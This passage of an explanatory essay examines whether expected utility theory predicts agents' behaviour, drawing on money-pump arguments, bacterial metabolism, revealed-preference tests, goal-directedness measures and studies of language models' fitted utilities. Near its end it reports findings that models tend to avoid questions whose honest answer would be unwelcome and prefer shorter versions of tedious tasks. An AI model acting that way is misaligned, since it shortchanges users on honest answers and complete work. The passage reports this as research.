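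The argument is strongest for resources that are useful for almost any purpose, such as money, energy and time. An agent that wastes them will usually get less of whatever else it wants. This can happen even if nobody is trying to exploit the agent, because ordinary events can lead it through the same series of trades.

### Would a capable agent fix its preferences?

Bales allows that exploitation can leave an agent worse off but doubts that capable agents will avoid it altogether. To exploit the woman with the apple, someone has to know about her cyclic preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the fruit to trade. Someone that determined could also lie to her, threaten her or use information she lacks, and consistent preferences wouldn't protect her from any of this.

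Making preferences fully consistent also takes effort that an agent might gain more by spending on something else, such as learning about the stock market. In a detailed model of the world, finding the option with the highest expected utility can take more computing power than any real agent has.

Successful organisations sometimes have cycles in their preferences. Suppose a company's board has three members who rank three plans like this:

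| Member | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Many boards decide by majority vote and still survive in competitive markets, presumably because nobody exploits the cycles or because voting has other advantages. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. People notice more differences between outcomes, which gives their preferences more ways to conflict.

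Violating an axiom doesn't always lead to a certain loss. Bales reports that nobody has found a money pump that works against people who violate continuity. For example, someone who won't accept any risk of death, however small, will pay a penny to remove a 1 per cent risk and also to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. She gets the risk reduction she paid for each time, even if her caution may seem excessive.

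The case for completeness is disputed. Suppose a woman can't decide whether a job in Leeds is better or worse than one in Cardiff, and still couldn't if the Leeds salary were cut by £1,000. She might give up the Leeds job for the Cardiff one, then give that up for the Leeds job at the lower salary. But she can avoid this loss by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down, which doesn't require her to rank Leeds against Cardiff. Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no money-pump argument for completeness in AI systems succeeds. Bales suspects that one does if we only want to model how they behave.

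### Pressure towards coherence

In 2021 Katja Grace defended a weaker conclusion, that incoherence creates pressure towards coherence. An agent that keeps paying for the same apple has a reason to change its preferences, even if it never becomes fully coherent. Bales thinks a version of this is plausible, especially in situations that the agent often meets or where others are likely to exploit it.

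This allows the forecaster to make only a weak prediction. The woman can break her cycle by reversing any one of her three preferences, and each change leaves her with a different favourite food. We could predict that she will break the cycle without knowing whether she will end up with an apple, a banana or a carrot.

Grace also questioned where the pressure toward coherence comes from. Suppose someone is willing to buy or sell an apple for \$1, and equally willing to do so for \$2. They can sell one apple for \$2 and buy two at \$1 each, or make the opposite trades and lose an apple. Since they are content with every trade, they implicitly value one apple as much as two. An outsider sees a loss when they end up with fewer apples, but by their own preferences they are no worse off. Grace had the impression that people become more coherent over time, but she wanted an argument that would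 also apply to minds unlike ours.

Bales describes a related problem for an agent that designs its own successor. Suppose an agent with the fruit cycle builds a successor that prefers carrots to apples. The successor will pay to swap an apple for a carrot. The original agent prefers apples to carrots, so it will think the successor is paying to become worse off.

### Has the theory predicted anything new?

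In September 2021, Ngo asked Yudkowsky which successful predictions expected utility theory had made. Yudkowsky answered that it rarely makes predictions that sound new, because people have usually already made them for shallower reasons. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people enjoy sex. Evolution explains why we don't mainly enjoy rolling down hills instead, though a sceptic may call the prediction common sense.

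He gave similar examples for expected utility. People want some things more than others, think some events more likely than others, and prefer actions that are likely to get them what they want most. If a new regulation stops someone from making money in one way, she will look for another. He also thought the Apollo programme was better evidence than anything in economics, since evolution had shaped humans to live on the savanna, yet they reached the moon.

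Ngo agreed that explaining known facts counts in a theory's favour, but he thought people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits those facts. Evolutionary theory has also led to new predictions, and he thought expected utility theory should too if it was equally deep.

Yudkowsky then asked what new prediction the idea of probability had ever made. Ngo suggested most applications of the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent quantities usually follows a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that he could then count every algorithm based on expected utility, such as those for deciding when to stop searching, as a prediction of expected utility theory, but he thought this would be too easy.

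In a later comment, he explained that probability theory is a piece of mathematics, like calculus, and so a different kind of theory from Newton's theory of gravity, which led astronomers to discover Neptune. We check whether the planets move as a particular calculation assumes, rather than judging calculus by whether it leads to the discovery of a planet. In the same way, he thought Ngo should ask whether a particular agent is close to the mathematical idea of expected utility.

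Ngo replied that asking how expected utility theory is wrong about AI makes sense only if the idea is definite enough to be wrong. He called it "a well-defined theory in very limited artificial domains", and thought that elsewhere people might be relying on vague intuitions about how to extend it. He compared the question to asking how fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy, where money also "flows". He wanted advance predictions because they help to distinguish a precise theory from a suggestive metaphor.

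Ngo asked Yudkowsky about an agent that turns down money because of its sense of honour. Yudkowsky said that honour might help the agent reach some further goal, even if the agent doesn't think of it that way. That may be true, but the answer shows why Ngo was worried. If we can explain both taking the money and refusing it, we haven't predicted either. To make a prediction, we would have to say in advance what honour is for and when the agent will ignore it.

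Penalty kicks support Yudkowsky's case better than the examples he gave. The minimax forecast of how often goalkeepers dive to each side was almost exactly right, and we couldn't have got that number from common sense. But a penalty kick has fixed rules, two opponents with opposite aims and, in that analysis, only two options for each player. That makes it close to the limited domains where Ngo accepted that the theory is well defined.

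### A test on bacteria

John Wentworth, another researcher who joined the discussion, proposed a new prediction about bacteria. A bacterium needs amino acids, energy (which it carries in a molecule called ATP), and other substances. It can often turn one substance into another and back, because different environments supply different amounts of each. Wentworth predicted that we can assign a value to every substance so that, at any given time, the cell suppresses all reactions that use up more value than they produce.

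Suppose turning A into B uses one unit of ATP, and turning B back into A uses none. If the cell runs the first reaction, B must be worth at least as much as A and the ATP together. If it runs the second, A must be worth at least as much as B. Both can be true only if ATP is worth nothing. A cell that needs energy therefore shouldn't run both reactions at once. If it did, it would use up ATP and end up with the A it started with, like the woman with the apple.

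Wentworth suggested testing expected utility by looking at what organisms store, such as fat. The value of a stored resource should be a weighted average of its values in possible future environments, with the same weights for every resource. Suppose fat will be worth 10 in a famine and 1 otherwise, while stored sugar will be worth 6 in a famine and 2 otherwise. If the organism treats fat as worth 2.8 now, it is acting as though the chance of famine were 20 per cent, so it should treat sugar as worth 2.8 too. If it treats sugar as worth 4, it is acting as though the chance were 50 per cent, and no single set of weights fits both values.

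Wentworth expected exceptions, especially in cells' signalling networks. Cells sometimes spend energy to keep a concentration steady or to respond quickly. He predicted that when biologists found an apparent waste of resources, they would usually discover that it did something useful. If they looked for a use and found none, he would count that as strong evidence against the theory. Another commenter compared this to thermodynamics. If an engine seems impossibly efficient, we look for a hidden energy source before we give up thermodynamics. A critic worried that this makes the theory too hard to refute, and it does unless biologists say in advance how they will recognise a useful function.

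Wentworth made the prediction without having seen any experimental results on it. No published study seems to have tested it in exactly that form, but biologists have done similar work since well before 2021. They often model a bacterium's metabolism by calculating which reaction rates would let it grow as fast as possible on the food it has. The calculation also gives each substance a value, much as Wentworth described. Those values follow from the model's mathematics, so finding them isn't evidence about real cells. The evidence comes from comparing the model's predictions with what the cells do.

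In 2002 Rafael Ibarra, Jeremy Edwards and Bernhard Palsson reported such a comparison for the bacterium *E. coli*. When they fed it glycerol, it grew more slowly than the model predicted. They then selected for fast growth for 40 days, or about 700 generations, and its growth rate rose to the predicted optimum. The advance prediction was right, and the result also fits Grace's idea of pressure towards coherence, since the bacteria started out inefficient and became less so. But the prediction depended on knowing the goal, which the experimenters had set by selecting for fast growth.

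Predicting which reactions a cell will use is harder. In 2007 Robert Schuetz, Lars Kuepfer and Uwe Sauer compared 11 possible objectives, such as maximising growth or ATP production, with the reaction rates measured in *E. coli* under six conditions. No single objective gave good predictions in all six. When food was scarce, the bacteria behaved as though they were getting the most growth or energy from it, but a different objective fitted better when food was plentiful.

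## How can one test whether an agent suits this kind of prediction?

The biologists who studied *E. coli* found out where growth predicted its reactions well by comparing their forecasts with measurements. We can similarly test a person, an animal or a program by checking whether its choices are consistent, whether a goal predicts its behaviour better than a plain list of reactions does, or whether our forecasts still hold when we change its situation.

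### Are its choices consistent?

Suppose a shopper makes two trips to a fruit stall, and the prices change in between:

| Price of an apple and a pear | What she buys | What it costs | What the other basket would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$1 and \$2 | 1 apple, 2 pears | \$5 | \$4 |
| \$2 and \$1 | 2 apples, 1 pear | \$5 | \$4 |

On each trip she could have bought the other basket and had a dollar left to spend on a little more fruit. So her first purchase implies that she prefers one apple and two pears to the other basket, and her second implies the opposite. If she always prefers more fruit, no utility function fits both purchases.

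Economists say that a purchase reveals a preference for the chosen basket over any other that cost no more. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases fits some utility function that rises with quantity if and only if these revealed preferences never run in a circle. A circle doesn't count if the two baskets compared at each step cost the same, because the buyer may like them all equally. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) calls this condition the generalised axiom of revealed preference.

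The theorem also gives a way to check. For each trip $i$, we look for a utility $U_i$ for the basket she bought and a positive number $\lambda_i$ for the value of an extra dollar on that trip. For every pair of trips they must satisfy

$$U_j \le U_i + \lambda_i\,(\text{cost of basket } j \text{ on trip } i - \text{cost of basket } i \text{ on trip } i)$$

For our shopper this means $U_2 \le U_1 - \lambda_1$ and $U_1 \le U_2 - \lambda_2$. Adding the two inequalities gives $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 \le 0$, which is impossible if both are positive.

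Few people are perfectly consistent over many choices, so Afriat also proposed a measure of how far they fall short, the critical cost efficiency index. We count another basket as a real alternative only if it cost no more than a fraction $e$ of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest $e$ at which the contradiction disappears. She spent \$5 and the other basket cost \$4, so her index is 4/5, or 0.8. At that level her purchases imply only that she likes the two baskets equally. Roughly, we can make sense of her choices if we allow her to waste a fifth of her money.

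Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) measured this index for more than a thousand Dutch adults in *Who Is (More) Rational?* According to the appendix, each participant divided tokens between a blue and a red account in 25 rounds, with an exchange rate that changed each round. One account, chosen at random, then paid out. The average index was about 0.88, with large differences between people and between social groups. In an earlier version of the paper, Choi and colleagues report that people with higher incomes and more education were more consistent, as were men and younger people.

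People whose consistency index was one standard deviation higher also had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, and the difference hardly changed after controlling for income, education, family structure, risk tolerance and personality. Perhaps people who choose consistently manage their money better, but the experiment can't rule out that something else causes both.

A high score doesn't always mean that someone is choosing well. A participant who put every token in the blue account in all 25 rounds would score a perfect 1, because her choices fit a utility function that counts only blue tokens. But the two accounts were equally likely to pay out, so she would have done better to choose red whenever it offered more tokens. The test is also too easy if prices never change and the shopper has more to spend each week, because nothing she buys can then contradict an earlier purchase.

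If she passes the test, we can rule out some of her possible next choices, but often not enough to predict which one she will make. Suppose she had bought one apple and three pears on the second trip, which also costs \$5. Her purchases would then be consistent. On a third trip, both fruits cost \$1 and she spends \$4 on whole fruit, so she can buy up to four apples and spend the rest on pears. If she remains consistent, she will buy one or two apples. Buying four pears, for example, would contradict her second trip, when she could have bought four pears for \$4 but chose one apple and three pears.

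So consistency rules out three of the five baskets, but each of the other two fits some utility function. Consistency in one kind of choice also doesn't show what someone will choose in another. The Alcoa employees' insurance choices were a poor guide to their pension choices, and they would have been no better a guide if the employees had chosen fruit with perfect consistency.

### Does a goal predict better than a list of reactions?

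An agent can be perfectly consistent just because it always does the same thing, so consistency doesn't show that its goals help us predict it. To test that, we can compare predictions based on its goals with predictions from the best description that leaves goals out. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) makes this comparison for a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons.

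The researchers described the triangle in two ways. As a device, it reacts to what is in front of it and to the direction of its last move, for example by turning whenever it meets a wall. As an agent, it wants to reach one of the balloons and usually steps along a shortest route, but sometimes makes a mistake. Each description covers many possibilities, such as different reactions or different balloons, so the researchers averaged over these to find the probability each description gives to the observed path. If the two descriptions are equally likely at the start and one gives the path ten times the probability that the other does, Bayes' rule implies that it ends up ten times as likely.

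The table shows how surprising each path was under the two descriptions, measured as the negative natural logarithm of its probability. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

| What the triangle did | Surprise as a device | Surprise as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
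| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then went to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path to the magenta balloon, the difference is 6.85, which makes the agent description about 940 times as likely ($e^{6.85}$). The agent description is also more likely for the triangle that took almost twice as many steps as it needed. A target can therefore be quite bad at reaching its goal and still be easier to predict from that goal.

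This comparison is about prediction, so it doesn't matter whether the target plans. Orseau and his co-authors give the example of a neural network from the Go program AlphaGo. The network plays well just by reacting to the board, without looking ahead. A full description of its reactions would be an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short.

The result depends on which descriptions and goals we include. When the triangle changed balloons halfway, the agent description won only because the researchers had allowed for a change of goal. With a single fixed goal, its surprise was 92.1, and the device description would have won. The wall-follower might look more like an agent if "stay close to a wall" were on the list of goals. The winning description can also be a poor predictor. On the random path, the device description has a 92 per cent probability, but giving each of the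 four directions a probability of a quarter would have produced a surprise of only 138.6, lower than that of either description.

We can't avoid the problem by including every possible device, because one of them would be a program that contains the goal and a planner and behaves exactly like the agent. The agent description could then be better than the device description by at most a fixed amount, however long we watched.

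### Measuring how goal-directed something is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a score that compares a goal with random guessing instead of with a device. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a single decision with $n$ options, it is

$$\text{MEG} = \max_\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ln \pi_\beta(d \mid s)\big] - \ln\frac{1}{n}$$

Here $\pi_\beta(d \mid s)$ is the probability that softmax gives to decision $d$ in situation $s$, if the agent has the goal we are testing. The expectation is over what the agent actually does. We choose whichever $\beta$ predicts best, so doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score.

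In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse can see where it is. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. With the best $\beta$, the predicted probability is also 80 per cent, so the average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½, or −0.69, and the difference is 0.19.

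| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 |
| 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Half the time | 0 |
| Never | 0.69 |

A mouse that never goes towards the cheese gets the top score because we can predict its behaviour perfectly from the cheese, using a negative $\beta$. This is the same ambiguity between a goal and its opposite that we saw when inferring values from behaviour.

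MacDermott and his co-authors also tried the score on a larger grid, where a program has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff while the wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. The score fell towards zero as they made the program move at random more often. It also fell when they enlarged the target area from one square to four, although the program still played perfectly. Reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of a goal, because more ways of behaving would reach it.

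The score depends heavily on what we measure. If we let the utility function depend on the agent's own actions, any agent that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the maximum score, because the trivial utility function fits it. The paper therefore advises against scoring a language model on the text it writes. We may also get a low score because we didn't think to test for what the agent wants.

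Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such choices make an objective measure impossible. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might not want the cheese if it could eat it only tomorrow. In one of their cases, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, so a mouse that wants this looks the same as one that doesn't. They also point out that if two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation soon becomes too large to do.

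They conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the thing it describes. I think they are right, but this matters more to someone who wants to know whether the mouse really has a goal than to a forecaster, who mainly wants a model that fits. The forecaster's problem is that the model may fit only in the situations where he has tested it. If the cheese had always been on the left, a mouse that always turned left would also score 0.69.

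### Do the forecasts survive a change?

We can tell those two mice apart by moving the cheese to the right. This is a transfer test, and it has four steps:

1. Fit the agent's values to its choices in one setting.
2. Change the options or the information, but keep the fitted values.
3. Write down a forecast before the agent chooses.
4. Compare the forecast with what it does, and with how well simpler methods would have predicted it.

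The change has to be one for which we would predict different behavior from the goal than from rival explanations. *Math for AI safety* gives the example of a thermostat that someone connects to an air conditioner instead of a heater. If we predict from the aim of keeping the room at 20 degrees, we expect the thermostat to switch the air conditioner off when the room gets cold. In fact it will run the air conditioner and make the room colder still. In an ordinary house, where the thermostat controls a heater, we would predict the same behavior from its aim as from its wiring, so we could never have told which explanation was right.

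Changing the information an agent has can also show us what it believes, if we know what it wants. Suppose a doctor wants to cure her patients. One drug cures half of them. Another cures 90 per cent of those with a certain gene, and she has her own estimate for the rest. We tell her how common the gene is in each group of patients. If she switches to the second drug when the figure passes 40 per cent, she must think it cures about 23 per cent of those without the gene, because 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 23 is about 50. We can then use that estimate to predict what she will do when a third drug becomes available.

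The fourth step matters because a forecast can look good when the task is easy. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) used people's choices in one part of an experiment to estimate their attitudes to risk and predict their choices in a later part. An AI program given no information about the person matched 65 per cent of the choices, so matching 70 per cent would be only a small improvement. The programs did better when given some of a person's earlier choices than when given the person's own description of their preferences. As few as two choices could help as much as the description.

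If a forecast fails, we can't tell from the test whether we were wrong about the agent's values, its beliefs or how it makes decisions. If the forecast succeeds, we have learned only about changes like the one we made. For example, correctly predicting what a mouse does when we move the cheese to the right doesn't let us predict what it will do when there is a cat.

### Do language models have utility functions?

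Language models are programs trained first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Nobody writes a utility function into them, but *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) claims that the models' choices increasingly look as though they come from one.

The researchers wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which one the model would prefer, with "A" and "B" as the only permitted answers. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order. Then they gave every outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, chosen so that this formula fitted the answers as well as possible:

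$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first 84 per cent of the time. Like softmax, this is a model of noise in choices.

The fitted utilities of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly predicted its usual answer for 92.0 per cent of the pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3 per cent for a program that answered at random. The fit was better for models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge (correlation 0.76). In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes formed a preference cycle. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility.

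With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, and the method normally uses only 9,000 of them, so predicting choices in the remaining pairs is a real out-of-sample test. But those pairs contain the same outcomes in the same form of question, so the test is closer to predicting more choices of the same kind than to predicting behavior in a different setting.

### What happens when the question changes

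Averaging over both orders can make a bias towards one position look like indifference. If a model always answers "A" for a certain pair, whichever outcome comes first, the average is 50 per cent, although anyone who knew the order could predict every choice. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found large biases towards one position in several of the 20 models they tested. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) proposes a direct check, using the probabilities that a model gives to each answer before it replies. If the model is indifferent and has no position bias, "A" and "B" should each get half the probability.

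In 2025 Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell presented the same questions to leading models in different formats and found that the models' cultural preferences were highly unstable. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a study by Rozen and others in which the apparent consistency of models' values depended largely on how the researchers asked about them.

These results show that the 92 per cent figure is a result about one kind of question, though not a fluke, since random answers would have produced nothing like it. People's answers to the disease problem also changed with the wording, and a forecaster could still predict them if he knew which version they had read. He could do the same with a language model, but he would then be predicting from the wording of the question as well as from the model's values.

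### From answers to actions

A model's answer to "which would you prefer?" has no consequences for it. Mazeika and his co-authors came closer to testing behaviour by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum, and checking whether it named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, did so 36.6 per cent of the time. This is evidence that the utilities carry over to a different format, but the models were still only saying what they would do.

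Wang and her colleagues therefore had models choose between two tasks and then start on the chosen one. The options were a shorter and a longer version of the same job, two questions to answer, or two pieces of professional work. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, so the pattern in *Utility Engineering* also appears when the choice determines what the model does next.

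Some of these preferences were strong enough to help a forecaster. The gap between the most and least popular kinds of question was typically over 600 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, so a model would choose the more popular kind about 97 per cent of the time. All 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. They chose the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors.

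The experiment didn't test whether a model's stated preferences would have predicted its choice of task. Wang and colleagues describe several other 2026 studies that address this more directly, with less encouraging results. Yamin and others compared stated with revealed preferences and found that models were only moderately coherent. Huang and others found that different models claimed almost identical values, but their behavior often didn't match. Part of the gap may come from the method, since *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues that it depends on how researchers elicit the two kinds of preference.

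Zhou and Ackerman tried something closer to a transfer test. If a model really prefers one outcome to another, offering it the preferred one as a reward should make it work harder. They found that such rewards had no reliable effect on how well models did their tasks. Perhaps the preferences are only habits of answering that don't affect the model's other behavior. But a model might also do no better because it was already doing its best, or because it didn't expect to get the reward. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary the model's beliefs about the reward and use tasks on which more effort clearly helps.
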